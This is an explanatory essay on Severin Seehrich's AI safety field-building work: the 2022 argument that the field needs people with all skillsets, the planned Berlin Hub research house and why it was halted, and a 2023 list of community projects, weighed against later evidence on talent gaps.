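# Severin T. Seehrich on building the AI safety community and supporting its researchers

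## Who Seehrich is, and the case for support work in AI safety

Severin T. Seehrich is a community organiser and facilitator from Berlin who wrote, mainly in 2022 and 2023, about the support that people working on AI safety need. AI safety is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Seehrich often calls the field "AGI safety" or "alignment". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The posts cover housing, paperwork, contacts, money and how people in the field treat one another, with hardly anything on the research itself. Such support work is usually called field-building, which means helping a research field grow and function through, for example, training, events, funding advice and shared services.

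In 2022 the field was small and closely tied to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to help others most and then do it. Much of the money came from EA donors, and many of the people came from EA groups, often through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Much of the public discussion took place on the EA Forum and LessWrong, an older site about reasoning and AI whose regulars call themselves rationalists. Not everyone liked the closeness to EA. In the comments on Seehrich's *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see* (2023), a member of the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed with another organiser that AI safety should be its own thing, and thought the field was now big enough to have its own infrastructure.

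Seehrich got involved through events. The first contact was with articles by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in EA, but Seehrich did not feel part of their target audience. An unconference in 2020, where participants proposed and ran the sessions themselves, made a much better impression. Seehrich remembered the people there as warm and "non-elitist", and suspected that a first meeting at one of the movement's professional conferences might not have led to a second.

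In 2021 Seehrich helped organise the summer research programme of CHERI, the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative. The EA Forum's entry *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* describes CHERI as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland that tried to draw students, researchers and professors into work on global catastrophic risks. CHERI has since become Pivotal Research (2024), and in 2024 it advertised a nine-week fellowship in London covering AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. The winter after the CHERI programme, after finishing a master's degree, Seehrich lived at CEEALAR, the former "EA Hotel" in Blackpool, England, which houses people working on EA projects at little or no cost. Seehrich reported that residents did none of the restocking and only part of the cooking and cleaning, which left them free to work.

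From the summer of 2022, Seehrich worked in Berlin, planning the Berlin Hub, a house for AI safety researchers that never opened. Meanwhile, Seehrich set out to run as many workshops and retreats as possible for the city's EA and rationalist groups, and also hosted EA Berlin meetups and introduced newcomers there. Seehrich has since left community building, and in a later EA Forum comment mentioned a "career transition from active EA community builder to baby influencer", apparently meaning a writer just starting to build an audience. The comment is probably from 2023, because it is part of a discussion of how EA should reform after the scandals of 2022. Seehrich's forum profile now lists "minds and social systems" as the subject of the writing and links to a blog.

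### The post of July 2022

Seehrich published *AGI Safety Needs People With All Skillsets!* on the EA Forum on 25 July 2022, and also on LessWrong. The idea came from a conversation between two field-builders, one of whom said somebody should write a forum post about it. The post starts from two beliefs that Seehrich had held for quite a while but had come to think were false: that only people with a background in computer science or mathematics can help with AI safety, and that only people smarter than oneself can.

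In arguing against both, Seehrich grants that the field needs as many gifted computer scientists as it can get, but says they would struggle to do their work without others who set up the organisations that employ them, find the money, run the retreats where they meet, design the websites and "wipe their office floors". They would also benefit from help with taxes, visas and health problems, and from coaching on their working habits. The researchers' output therefore depends on other people's work, and anyone who strengthens a weak part of that support contributes to the research.

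Seehrich then lists missing skills, based on talks with other field-builders. The list includes operations staff (the people who keep an organisation running), personal assistants, event organisers, discussion leaders for introductory courses, lawyers, founders, communicators and software engineers. Bookkeeping and personnel work each have their own branch. Bookkeeping includes accounts payable, accounts receivable and auditing, while personnel work includes hiring, visa support, and calculating living costs, taxes and health insurance. Seehrich also names some less expected careers that had proved useful. Rob Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety, Tereza Flidrova is an architect, and CEEALAR has cooks and cleaners.

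Most of the first commenters wanted to add to the list. Thomas Woodside proposed people with a technical background who also write well. Woodside argued that many of the best researchers dislike writing, are slow at it or don't do it very well, and that a writer has to understand the material without being a top researcher. Amber Dawn, a strong writer with no technical training, asked where to begin. Seehrich recommended the technical track of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course whose core readings took two to three hours a week, and suggested learning on the job as an editor for Stampy, a question-and-answer site about AI safety that volunteers were then building.

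PCO Moore's comment is harder to reconcile with the post's open invitation. Moore argued that poor communication about AI risk does harm, because overconfidence, heavy jargon and a hint of fanaticism limit funding and create opponents. Moore also wanted more communicators. But if Moore is right, a bad communicator is worse for the field than none, and the same is presumably true of a careless bookkeeper or someone who gives wrong advice on visas.

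### What support can take off a researcher's desk

The post describes only in general terms how the help would work, so an invented example may help. A researcher from outside the EU lives in Berlin on a one-year grant and belongs to no organisation. They spend part of the week on a residence permit, and part working out how the tax office treats a research grant and which health insurance a person without an employer can get. The grant runs out in nine months, so they also have to write an application for the next one. They have to set up routine code before they can run any experiment, and turn a half-finished result into something other people can read.

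Somebody else could do much of this work. A person who knows the visa rules can prepare the permit papers. An accountant can handle the taxes and, having seen the same case before, may need an hour for what takes a newcomer two days. Better still, an organisation can act as "employer of record", formally employing the researcher and running the payroll and insurance. In the 2023 list, Seehrich mentions that national EA groups such as EA Germany offer this service, and proposes umbrella organisations for AI safety in countries that have none. Seehrich notes that starting one mostly requires skill in operations and finance, not a comprehensive overview of the field. Seehrich also returns to the theme of the 2022 post in the list, under the heading "Support AGI safety researchers with your skills", and points to grantwriting as a possible career in the comments. A software engineer could take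 on some of the routine coding, which one independent researcher complained about in the same discussion, and Woodside's technical writer could take on the draft.

Supervision and stable funding remain problems, and they may be the largest ones. Another independent researcher, in London, commented on the 2023 list that it is hard to build research skills without feedback from people with more experience. A third, a year into the field, ranked stable funding "by far above all else". A bookkeeper can't provide supervision. A grantwriter can help with funding, but as long as all the applicants rely on the same few funders, improving one researcher's application partly just shifts money away from another. The field benefits more clearly when the grantwriter brings in donors from outside EA, which the 2023 list also recommends.

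### Who gets hired

It is hard to deny that research depends on supporting work. But as evidence that the field was short of people to do that work, the post cites only conversations with field-builders, and no vacancies, salaries or numbers of applicants. It ends by promising that readers can find their niche "even if you don't bring any of these particular skill sets", which doesn't follow from the need for supporting work. An office needs clean floors, for example, but it can usually hire a cleaner locally. The field needs a budget for a role like that, and a reader who gives up another career to fill it may add very little.

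The signs were mixed even then. In the discussion of the 2023 list, a researcher at the non-profit FAR AI said the field had many short programmes for beginners but very few full-time posts after them. A newcomer agreed, writing that there were "just no positions for people like me". Seehrich conceded that the field was "sort of underfunded", especially after the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major EA donor, and advised newcomers to book a career call with AI Safety Support, which turned nobody away. These complaints were mainly about research jobs, but support jobs were probably scarce too, since an organisation without money for researchers is unlikely to hire many event managers.

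The general claim is now close to the accepted view. 80,000 Hours, whose articles once left Seehrich feeling that they were written for other people, now has an undated article that makes much the same point. In *AI safety needs more than engineers*, Avital describes assuming that the field had use only for technical talent and money, and studying medieval history instead. Clay (2025) argued on the EA Forum that the field's training leans towards producing researchers, although its leaders broadly agree that research is not the most neglected role.

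Topaz and colleagues (2026) quantify the complaint in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*. By "generalists" they mean people such as programme managers, operators, chiefs of staff and founders. They counted around 20 research fellowships, which would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and roughly seven for other kinds of work, with about 300 places. They report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the core requirements. The applicant figures are based on the writers' own hiring experience and conversations with about 30 leaders in the field. The post also announces a new residency for generalists, so its writers had some reason to find a large gap.

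Zurek (2026) reaches a similar view more tentatively in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a broader review from the same spring. It draws on about three years of published material on hiring and five interviews with senior operations staff. Zurek found that operations posts are among the hardest to fill, but found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, another group on Seehrich's list. Zurek had been in the field for only four months and warned that a handful of people and organisations write most of what is public. Topaz was among those who commented on the draft. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a 2026 panel discussion, cites "two recent analyses" that agree on the diagnosis, but their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, nobody in this literature claims that good generalists are easy to find, and people who do the hiring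 are in a position to know.

Zurek's review makes a distinction between "hard ops" and "soft ops" that is useful for judging the 2022 post. Hard ops are jobs such as finance and law, for which organisations can typically hire from outside the AI safety community. Soft ops are jobs such as running a programme or managing talent, which require knowledge of the field, so the hires often have to come from inside it. Seehrich's list mixes the two. The bookkeepers, auditors and lawyers on it are weak examples of a bottleneck, however necessary their work is, because they are the easiest for the field to find on the open market. The scarce people are those who could lead operations in a growing organisation and who also know AI safety well. According to Zurek, the available candidates are mostly juniors who share the mission or seniors who don't.

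The first belief Seehrich disputes, that only computer scientists and mathematicians can help, looks as false on this evidence as the post said. The second is harder to dismiss, because the bar for non-research work is also high. That work requires experience, as well as context that is difficult to pick up from outside. People normally acquire this context through fellowships, but most fellowships select for research skills, so Zurek thinks a generalist's most promising route to a job is through personal connections. BlueDot Impact also calls the way in "largely informal".

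Talk of a talent shortage can therefore mislead applicants, and some have said so. One commenter on Zurek's review pointed out that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open worldwide are for technical people. Another questioned Zurek's remark that there are "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. Zurek replied that such people do exist, but that employers have no obvious place to look for them. That describes a difficulty in finding talent rather than a lack of it. A third commenter agreed with the second, writing that the environmental movement alone has been building organisations for more than a century, and that if the field is content with the people it already has, it should not say that the others don't exist.

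Applicants bear most of the burden of the mismatch. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* estimated that candidates might collectively spend thousands of hours applying for a single post, and suggested joint recruitment rounds and shared lists of people who have already passed an initial selection. In the replies to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), someone looking to hire generalists doubted the common advice to write in public. This person thought candidates should show clear success at the work they want to be hired for, but admitted that success is particularly hard to show in generalist roles.

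## The Berlin Hub: a planned house for AI safety researchers, and why it was given up

The Berlin Hub was Seehrich's attempt to provide much of this support in one house. AI safety researchers would have lived and worked there together, with staff to cook and clean. Seehrich and Laura Cerisier, who was in charge of operations, announced the house in April 2022 in an EA Forum post, *The Berlin Hub*. They later renamed the project Ithaka and halted it late that year.

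### The plan of April 2022

The two founders planned the Hub to fill a gap they saw in mainland Europe. Many people in Europe wanted to do alignment research, but the mainland had almost no organisations that could take them in. A spreadsheet kept by JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, who advised the project, listed at least 42 such people. Those who worked alone had to sort out money, mentors and taxes for themselves, and stay motivated without colleagues. The spreadsheet is decent evidence that these people existed, but not that they would move to Berlin and share a house. The Hub never opened, so it is unknown how many would have done so.

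The founders wanted to rent a hotel or similar building with 15 to 25 bedrooms for two to three years. They hoped to find one in Berlin's Wedding district, near an office called TEAMWORK. According to *Introducing TEAMWORK*, the fundraising organisation Effektiv Spenden had rented that office in May 2021 as a coworking space for the EA community. Guests at the house would get food and a room for little or nothing, along with workshops and mentoring. Scholars would visit, and a few early-stage researchers and mentors would receive stipends. Almost anyone suitable could stay for less than a month, while a mix of expert advisers and resident voters would probably decide who got the free long-term places. A first cohort would live in the house for one to three months and work out its norms before anyone else moved in for longer. If the house filled up, the founders imagined opening others in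 Portugal, Prague or the Canary Islands.

They had €120,000 in seed funding from one private donor, and another had loosely committed €40,000 a year.

Much of the planning was about keeping the house healthy. Seehrich thought that shared houses founded to save the world had a poor record, and a resident who depends on one house for a bed, friends and work can find it hard to leave. The founders therefore considered a fund for temporary rooms elsewhere, and wanted residents to have backup plans and take regular time away. An outsider would interview people at least once a year, and staff would have to read about how such groups go wrong. The culture would centre on research and projects, while people outside the house would provide any therapy and coaching.

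The founders called the house a minimum viable product (MVP), the smallest version of a project that can show whether the idea works, but admitted that a truly minimal one would have been smaller. They argued that a short trial could not test what they most wanted to know: whether senior and junior people would form a community, whether an exchange with other houses would work, and whether researchers would begin to settle in Berlin. Their fallback was 10 to 15 bedrooms for one year. They thought CEEALAR had already shown that a subsidised house could work, since it had run for almost four years, through Brexit and the pandemic.

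### How the Hub would have differed from CEEALAR

In the comments, Seehrich named three benefits of living together: lower costs, fewer chores, and projects that can benefit from one another. CEEALAR did very well on cost, which Seehrich recalled as about £6,500 per person per year, but less well on collaboration. In three months there, Seehrich mostly saw people working side by side on their own projects, with some feedback over dinner. A commenter who had also stayed there agreed that there was less collaboration than one might hope for.

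Berlin could not compete with Blackpool on price, so the Hub would have to make up for it through collaboration, which is why the founders restricted it to longtermists. Another commenter found this odd and asked why a house should turn away, say, someone starting a charity for people alive today. Seehrich replied that people whose interests hardly overlap have little reason to work together, and that someone who is good at making pizza should run a pizza booth and not sell haircuts on the side. This satisfied the commenter, but the Hub's case now rested on collaboration, the benefit for which CEEALAR offered the least evidence. Residents in Blackpool had lived cheaply together and got on with their work, but this did not show that a shared house produces joint research.

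Seehrich also expected a building in or around Berlin to cost far more than CEEALAR's hotel. Seehrich remembered that Greg Colbourn, CEEALAR's founder, had paid around £100,000 to £200,000 for the hotel, and estimated that this would cover one to four years of rent in Berlin. Buying a suitable building would cost an estimated €1 million in the surrounding countryside and up to €12 million in the inner city. The cheapest good options were apartment buildings in the outer districts, which avoided the zoning problems of turning a hotel into long-term housing but had no large central kitchen. Living there might have been more like sharing a big flat than living at CEEALAR.

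Seehrich also planned to charge rent by default, because the residents who would gain most from the Hub were likely to have some money already, from a technology job they had just left or a first research grant. The decision was also tactical, as Seehrich had heard that the main EA funders were suspicious of CEEALAR's free stays.

Close collaboration also carried a risk, which Seehrich raised without prompting from the critics. People who share a house, a field and a set of beliefs may come to think alike. CEEALAR was safer in this respect because its residents were more varied and moved on faster. Seehrich proposed visiting scholars, short-term guests and dinners with the local community as remedies, and expected to spend much of the community manager's job on the problem. These remedies might have helped, but the admission filter would have worked against them by selecting people for what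 they had in common.

On LessWrong, someone who had lived in a cooperative house called the undertaking "extremely difficult" and thought that also being a research organisation was quite ambitious. They warned mostly about admitting the right people, dealing with the wrong ones and keeping the kitchen sink clean.

### From delay to halt

By the summer of 2022, registering the charity in Germany had already taken two months and could take another six. The founders had found a house that would have been perfect, but landlords did not want to rent to a charity that did not exist yet and was backed by anonymous crypto donors.

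Then cryptocurrency prices crashed, and one of the two funders lost a lot of money. He remained committed, and the founders could still pay for a first year, but they did not want to press him to withdraw money at the worst moment, so they moved the launch to spring or summer 2023. Cerisier kept working on the project remotely while training as a retreat organiser in California.

Seehrich also gave non-financial reasons for the delay. The house rules, the residents' contracts and a document on the project's risks were all unfinished. Seehrich also worried about being the wrong kind of host, having mainly run communication training and self-development workshops, often for people who like routines and sharing circles. A house run that way might attract more of the same people and put off everyone else, and this would be hard to correct because the first residents would shape who came later.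 The workshops Seehrich ran in Berlin over the following months were partly meant to address this concern.

Meanwhile a competitor, Aurea, had opened in the Friedrichshain district. In 2022 EA Berlin invited people to a meetup at this "new longtermist group house", which had a coworking space and a roof terrace. About 35 people came to the first meetups there, according to a later EA Berlin invitation. FTX collapsed in November of that year.

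Soon afterwards Seehrich announced the halt. Aurea had greatly reduced what another house in Berlin would add, and the remaining money would have paid for only 8 to 10 bedrooms. With funds short across the movement, Seehrich thought it better to sustain existing projects than to pay for an ambitious new one. The argument from Aurea is weaker than the one from funding, because Seehrich acknowledged that the two houses had somewhat different aims, and a group house of paying tenants does little for a researcher who needs a mentor or a stipend. The loss of funding probably mattered more than its place in the announcement suggests.

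### Which lessons the events support

Seehrich's post-mortem, posted as a comment under the original announcement, is mostly about planning errors. Even if crypto had kept its value, the founders would have missed their first launch date, because in the summer of 2022 the Hub had no registered charity and no finished house rules. The halt had more to do with the collapse of FTX, which would have hurt any house that relied on donations, however well planned.

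The best-supported lesson is to find the people before the building. Seehrich concluded that a core group of 5 to 10 residents, found through retreats and personal contacts, could have rented a flat together. They would not have needed to set up a charity, and they would have needed far less outside money. Aurea is good evidence for this, because its founders faced the same housing market in the same year. They began with a private flat, saw how living together went and then expanded. Seehrich and Cerisier had no residents, and worked instead on the house's legal form, application process and culture.

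This also makes the crypto crash look less like pure bad luck. Seehrich wrote that the founders could not have withdrawn the donor's money earlier because the charity's paperwork was not in order, and that the one clear improvement would have been applying to more funders early in the year. But they needed the charity only because they were planning a large house that ran on donations, and they would have had much less to lose if they had started smaller.

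A single comparison is limited evidence. Aurea had a head start because its flat already existed when work on the Hub began, and its founders had set themselves an easier task. Starting small would probably have got Seehrich a second Aurea, but it is unclear whether that could have grown into the incubator for research groups that Seehrich dreamed of.

The advice to build small test versions reverses the founders' original argument but does not quite refute it. Seehrich now wished they had run a series of increasingly long retreats, followed by a shared flat. They would have learned whether people got on and wanted to live together, but little about visiting scholars or an exchange programme, which was their reason for starting big. They had underestimated how many things had to go right before they could test anything.

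Seehrich's regret about not working with local people from the start is partly hindsight, as Seehrich acknowledged. The planning began at CEEALAR, so the founders did not network in person in Berlin until the summer. Seehrich thought that better contacts would have helped with the search for a building, because many good places in Berlin are never publicly listed. But the founders did find a suitable house, and lost it because of who the tenant would have been. They also already had a local contact in Manuel Allgaier, then director of EA Germany, who was one of their advisers. The lesson applies better to the volunteers, because many people offered to help but most lived elsewhere. Seehrich found little to hand over to them, as most tasks were desk work that changed quickly and required an overview of the whole project.

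During the months in Blackpool, Seehrich noticed that residents have the most energy for new people when they first arrive, and that this energy fades as newcomers keep turning up. Seehrich therefore planned for the Hub to host short-term guests together for the first three weeks of each month and leave the core group to itself for the rest. The idea was sensible, but the Hub was given up before it could be tried.

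Finally, Seehrich wrote that the founders' styles of working and communicating "could have been a more perfect match", and recommended that future co-founders spend a weekend or a week away together before they start. Seehrich did not connect the mismatch with any particular delay, so outsiders can't tell how much it mattered.

### The AI Safety Europe retreat

A few months after the halt, Carolin Basilowski and Magdalena Wache organised an event similar to the retreats Seehrich wished the Hub had begun with. The invitation, *AISER AIS Europe Retreat*, offered 40 to 80 people a free long weekend near Berlin from 30 March to 2 April 2023, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker. Wache reports in *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* that 67 people came, about half of them students, and that all but one lived in Europe. The retreat was an unconference with a timetable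 that started out empty.

Seehrich, who had come into EA through such an event, wrote in a later comment that the retreat had worked "wonderfully" in combining flat hierarchies with a professional atmosphere, and praised its clear separation of the personal and the professional. German unconferences, by contrast, had moved away from professional topics and become a summer camp that volunteers run and participants pay for, no longer affiliated with EA.

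One commenter on the retrospective worried that without quality control, persuasive but weak research ideas could mislead people. An organiser answered that participants were free to leave any session, and that one of the most useful sessions had been an unpolished talk by a non-expert, in a group small enough for plenty of questions.

Four months later Wache surveyed the participants. Of the 36 who replied, 26 mentioned useful contacts and seven had started research collaborations with people they met there. Two had applied to SERI MATS, a research training programme, because of the retreat and got into its in-person part. Almost half the participants did not reply, and those who got little out of the weekend were probably less likely to. Even so, seven collaborations is a good result for three days. It supports the Hub's central hope that researchers who meet in person will start working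 together, though they may not need to share a house to do so.

### Berlin in 2025 and 2026

Aurea grew, and its focus broadened. On an undated page, Aurea describes two flats 200 metres apart and a community of "founders, researchers, artists, students, builders, and thinkers". Rents of €400 to €1,200 a month cover all costs. People who want to live there long-term stay for a trial month, and the community then decides by consensus whether to accept them. The mission is still to make the future of humanity go well, but AI safety has no special place on the page. The invitation to a later dinner, *Aurea x Æthos Berlin*, was for ambitious people in biotech, finance, longevity and AI. Seehrich may have been waiting to see whether a home for AI safety researchers would grow out of Aurea, but Aurea seems to have developed in a different direction.

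Much of that growth has come through AI Safety Berlin, a network of people in research, policy and field-building whose organisers include Manuel Allgaier, the Hub's former adviser. In April 2025 it held an open meetup with a talk on how AI could cause catastrophes. AI Safety Berlin and students at the Hertie School, a Berlin policy university, planned for about 200 people at a 2026 discussion of Europe's future with AI. The professional core is much smaller. In an undated invitation, *AI Governance Berlin*, Allgaier and a colleague counted at least 10 people in the city who worked on AI governance, and more than 30 others with relevant expertise.

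The network's coworking has developed roughly as the post-mortem recommended. For *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace*, the organisers bought day passes at about €30 each for people who could not pay, and 15 people came. By 2026 they were renting desks at CIC, a large shared office building (*AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC*). The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, opened a research space next door on 1 April. Its manager, Royes, reported in *A Node Manager's Diary April and May* (2026) that AI Safety Berlin would soon have nine resident desks and that the two groups had lunch together every second week. Nobody has to live there, and the organisers can give up a few desks if the money runs out.

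The German government is also setting up an AI safety institute. Invest in Berlin, a site promoting the city to businesses, presents the institute as a sign that Berlin is becoming a serious hub. But LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that the institute will begin as a "virtual institution" built on two existing federal agencies, so it may bring few new people to the city at first.

The idea of housing researchers persists. CEEALAR still takes residents in Blackpool, now for six weeks at first and up to a year in total, and asks applicants how their work reduces existential risk. This is closer to the selection Seehrich wanted for Berlin than to the open admissions of 2022. In Germany, Jessica Pu Wang has founded Safe AI Germany (SAIGE), which runs a three-month online incubator. The Foresight Institute, which supports her work, writes that before 2026 the country "lacked a dedicated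 home for AI safety talent and research", much the same gap that Seehrich and Cerisier had described four years earlier. Wang now plans a residential fellowship in Berlin.

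## The 2023 list of projects for the AI safety field

In December 2022, at about the time the Berlin Hub ended, Seehrich organised the CanAIries Winter Getaway, a two-week retreat on AGI safety run as an unconference. The retreat produced a list of projects that somebody ought to start, which Seehrich published in January 2023 as *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*. Seehrich does not claim sole credit for any of the ideas and thanks six people for contributions and comments. One of them, Jonathan Claybrough, is also the contact for a training camp that Seehrich wanted to see expanded, so the proposal to expand it probably came from someone already involved.

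Parts of the list reflect recent events in Berlin. Seehrich advises anyone founding an organisation to keep administration to a minimum, check whether somebody else already offers the service, and build an MVP "before going big and ambitious".

### Bringing people together

Seehrich found it odd that the field still had no global conference. A conference would let people meet and make the field look more credible.

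A second proposal was a retreat for 60 to 80 senior researchers. Most retreats at the time served students and people early in their careers. Conferences consisted mainly of talks and one-to-one meetings, which pass on knowledge but leave little time to work out new ideas. Seehrich suggested that about 80% of the participants should be researchers and the rest funders, decision-makers and influential field-builders. The retreat could be held on working days so that employers could send their staff. It would spread ideas between research approaches, organisations and continents.

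Seehrich names no risk here, but the obvious downside is that it would take time from people who have little to spare. The Berlin retreat of spring 2023 gives some reason to think they would come, since about half its participants already worked in the field. In the comments on *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective*, Wache, who had also contributed to Seehrich's list, argued that a few contacts account for most of the value of networking, so somebody who knows 200 people can still gain a lot from meeting ten more if one of them becomes a good collaborator. Nine participants had left the retreat intending to start a project, and Wache would have guessed that about five would follow through. More than nine people started one. But Wache also found nobody there too junior to be worth talking to, which weakens the case for inviting only senior people.

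### Coordinators and superconnectors

Seehrich also wanted the field to have "AGI Safety Coordinators" to help people who don't know whom to ask. They would know what everyone was doing, publish useful resources and tell people whom they should work with, but would have no particular power to make decisions. Ideally they would also connect safety researchers with people in AI policy, since Seehrich thought the two groups rarely met. Some members of AI Safety Support already did similar work, but they were known mostly to newcomers, and a coordinator would have to be known to the established organisations too.

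Seehrich also proposed an online map to which coordinators could add themselves. An earlier site, EA Hub, tried to list every member of the EA community but failed because taking part required too much effort from each person. A directory of key contacts by location would probably never exceed about 200 entries, and a handful of people could maintain it. The narrower scope is a sensible correction, but letting coordinators add themselves gives a large research organisation no reason to trust them.

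An exchange under the list shows why the role might be useful. An independent researcher in London asked for people to work alongside, and Seehrich, who knew the field, pointed to the London AI Safety Hub, which was listed in a directory called aisafety.community. The researcher had never heard of the directory, and its invitation link did not work. Seehrich got the link repaired by reporting it, and later explained that such links expire after a month.

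Akash Wasil, whose 2022 list of 11 projects was one of two lists that inspired Seehrich's, proposed a more ambitious version of the idea called "superconnecting". Superconnectors would go to EA conferences and run retreats to find promising people who had not yet had much support, and then help them get money, contacts and mentors. Some would make grants themselves. Superconnectors would therefore have much more influence over careers than Seehrich's coordinators, and much would depend on how well they judged people.

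Seehrich put up "a rallying flag" for anyone who could imagine working on superconnecting, especially in Europe. In the same comment, Seehrich wrote that most of the expected impact of Ithaka, as the Berlin Hub was by then called, would come from superconnecting. Seehrich also offered to help with versions that had no shared house, either as a co-founder or adviser or by introducing the founders to each other. On this view, the building was mainly a means of connecting people, which helps explain why Seehrich could give it up and move straight on to coordinators and retreats.

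### Money, and a grant writer who is paid only on success

The list appeared about two months after FTX collapsed, and Seehrich wanted the field to find money outside EA. Volunteers could proofread applications, and others could compile lists of funders, including national ones. Seehrich mentions a German-language book of funding sources for charities. The lists would need upkeep. The Future Funding List, which Seehrich recommends as an example, still included FTX's own fund on 19 January 2023. Field-builders would also have to learn to explain their work to funders with different values and vocabulary, which many field-builders had never needed to do.

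Seehrich's most specific suggestion is a professional grant writer who gets paid only if the application succeeds. Small organisations could afford this, and the writer would have a reason to do good work and would learn from the results.

Suppose an application takes 20 hours and has a 25% chance of winning €60,000. A writer who wants €50 an hour could charge a flat €1,000, which the client loses if the application fails. To earn the same on average from a fee paid only on success, the writer would have to charge €4,000. The client then pays nothing if the application fails, and the writer has a reason to put in more work. If ten more hours raise the chance to 35%, they earn the writer an extra €400 on average, compared with nothing under the flat fee. But that is only €40 an hour, so the writer may still stop early, even though those hours would add €6,000 to the client's expected grant.

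A bigger problem is which clients the writer would choose. At the same fee, an established group with a 50% chance of success earns the writer €100 an hour on average, and a newcomer with a 10% chance earns them €20. The writer will prefer the established group, which needs the help least. The newcomer would have to offer €20,000, a third of the grant, to be equally attractive. The writer also gains from overselling a project, and it's hard to tell from a rejection whether the writing or the project was at fault. A modest flat payment with a bonus for success would probably work better for newcomers, if a donor covered the flat part.

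Seehrich also wanted somebody to write a guide to frugal living for people in AI safety. Researchers who spend less have less need for a day job, and the same grant money can support more people. But Seehrich saw a risk that the guide would appeal most to junior people with few contacts, who might move somewhere cheap and far from everyone else in the field. They would then lose the conversations that improve their ideas and the connections that could later get them a job. Seehrich therefore thought a good guide should warn against living too far from others in the field to save money.

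### Reaching new people

Several proposals would bring more people into the field. Effisciences, a French group, had run several rounds of a machine-learning camp called ML4Good and could send teachers abroad, but it needed local organisers to find a venue and sign up participants. Seehrich also wanted better curricula, but warned that mediocre ones would probably do harm by drawing attention away from good existing ones.

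Another suggestion was to hold workshops at good universities in countries that EA had neglected, such as India, Japan and countries in Eastern Europe, South America and Africa. Seehrich argued that talent is spread much more evenly around the world than the field's recruitment. Morocco, Tunisia and Algeria have good mathematics departments, and a cheap first step might be to pay for talented graduates to do a fellowship at a leading safety organisation. When a commenter asked which universities would be suitable, Seehrich could not name any, and admitted that this was one of the retreat's suggestions "where I felt least qualified to pass judgment". Seehrich assumed that anyone well placed to do the work would have family or other ties to the country and would know where to start.

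One unusual proposal was to use Street Epistemology to reach capabilities researchers, the people who make AI systems more powerful. If more of them worried about safety, dangerous progress might slow down. Seehrich reported a general view in the community that outreach to them would be extremely valuable if it succeeded and extremely dangerous if it failed, so hardly anyone tried. Street Epistemology, which began as an atheist response to Christian street preachers, is a Socratic way of talking in which one person helps another examine why they hold a belief and how confident they should be in it. The questioner doesn't have to win an argument and only needs to know enough to follow the other person, so Seehrich thought a basic background in machine learning might be enough.

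As a first step, a safety researcher who is good at explaining things would appear on a major Street Epistemology YouTube channel. The hope was that some of the channel's practitioners would become concerned about AI and join the field. Even then, several steps would remain before anyone at an AI company changed their mind. There is also some tension between using open questioning and deciding in advance which answer people should reach. A capabilities researcher who noticed this might trust the next safety researcher less, and would be quite likely to ask questions that a beginner can't answer.

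### The shortage of senior researchers

The main objection came from Jérémy Scheurer, the FAR AI researcher who thought the field had too few full-time posts. In *All of Jérémy Scheurer's Comments + Replies*, he argued that large organisations could hire only a few people a year, so the field needed more organisations. But founding one takes experienced researchers with good judgement and their own agenda, and there were too few of them. Meanwhile, juniors who finished a training programme mostly lived on grants as independent researchers. Scheurer doubted that many would become senior this way, since they had nobody to learn from. He also thought it was risky, because even a mediocre PhD earns a title, while two unsuccessful years of independent research look bad on a CV.

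One reply was that Einstein did his best work outside such a structure, and that independent work suits a field whose basic ideas are still unsettled. This is true of a few people, but it is a weak plan for hundreds.

Wasil agreed that the field needed more senior researchers, but did not think competition within it was bad. Funding was still easier to get for independent safety research than for most other independent research, and many PhD programmes accept fewer than 10% of applicants. Wasil thought part of the trouble was that people did not know which funders to approach or what they could ask for. Wasil also worried that people who could not get grants would join the companies building AGI, where money and prestige might cloud their judgement. Scheurer answered that the complaint had not been about funding, and agreed that competition was good. Wasil then guessed that the best junior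 researchers could lead teams after a year or two of their own research, so training them would also produce senior researchers.

Replying to a newcomer who agreed with Scheurer, Seehrich discussed money and career advice but did not address the lack of supervisors. Others had noticed the shortage too. A commenter on Wasil's 2022 list reported asking an organiser of SERI MATS (now MATS) whether there could be a second version elsewhere. The organiser said that only one could survive, because only about 15 people could do that kind of mentoring.

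If Scheurer was right, ML4Good, new curricula and university outreach would mostly have increased the number of junior researchers waiting for posts. The frugality guide would have let them wait longer, which might give some of them time to produce good work but would not give them a supervisor. A coordinator could help them find each other and perhaps find the few mentors with time to spare.

The proposals on money would do more, because a new organisation needs funding before it can hire anyone. The umbrella organisations that Seehrich wanted for countries without one would also do more, since they could take over a small team's administration. The senior retreat might introduce people who could found something together, though it would not create senior researchers. Roman Leventov, another commenter, proposed a more direct measure that is not on the list. Because Anthropic, Redwood Research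 and the Alignment Research Center had all been founded by people who had left existing labs, he suggested an incubator that would offer funding and strategy help to lab staff who wanted to start their own. The riskiest proposal might also have helped, because a capabilities researcher who moves to safety already knows how to run a research project and could supervise others much sooner than a student could.

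Wasil's optimism about mentors has held up fairly well. The research fellowships that Topaz and colleagues counted for 2026 could not have run with 15 mentors unless standards had fallen very far. But jobs are still scarce, so Scheurer's worry about where all these people would go is still a good one. *AI safety undervalues founders* blames the scarcity partly on the field's habit of paying more attention to researchers than to people who build organisations.

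### What happened to the ideas

Ollie Base of the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism was already "(lightly) exploring" an AI safety conference for 2024, according to *All of OllieBase's Comments + Replies*. Base gave a 75% chance that the team would support an AI safety event of at least 100 people by the end of 2024, and a 55% chance for one of at least 500. Seehrich asked why the probabilities weren't higher and offered to look for someone to lead the project full-time. Base replied that the difficulty was getting research groups and funders to back it.

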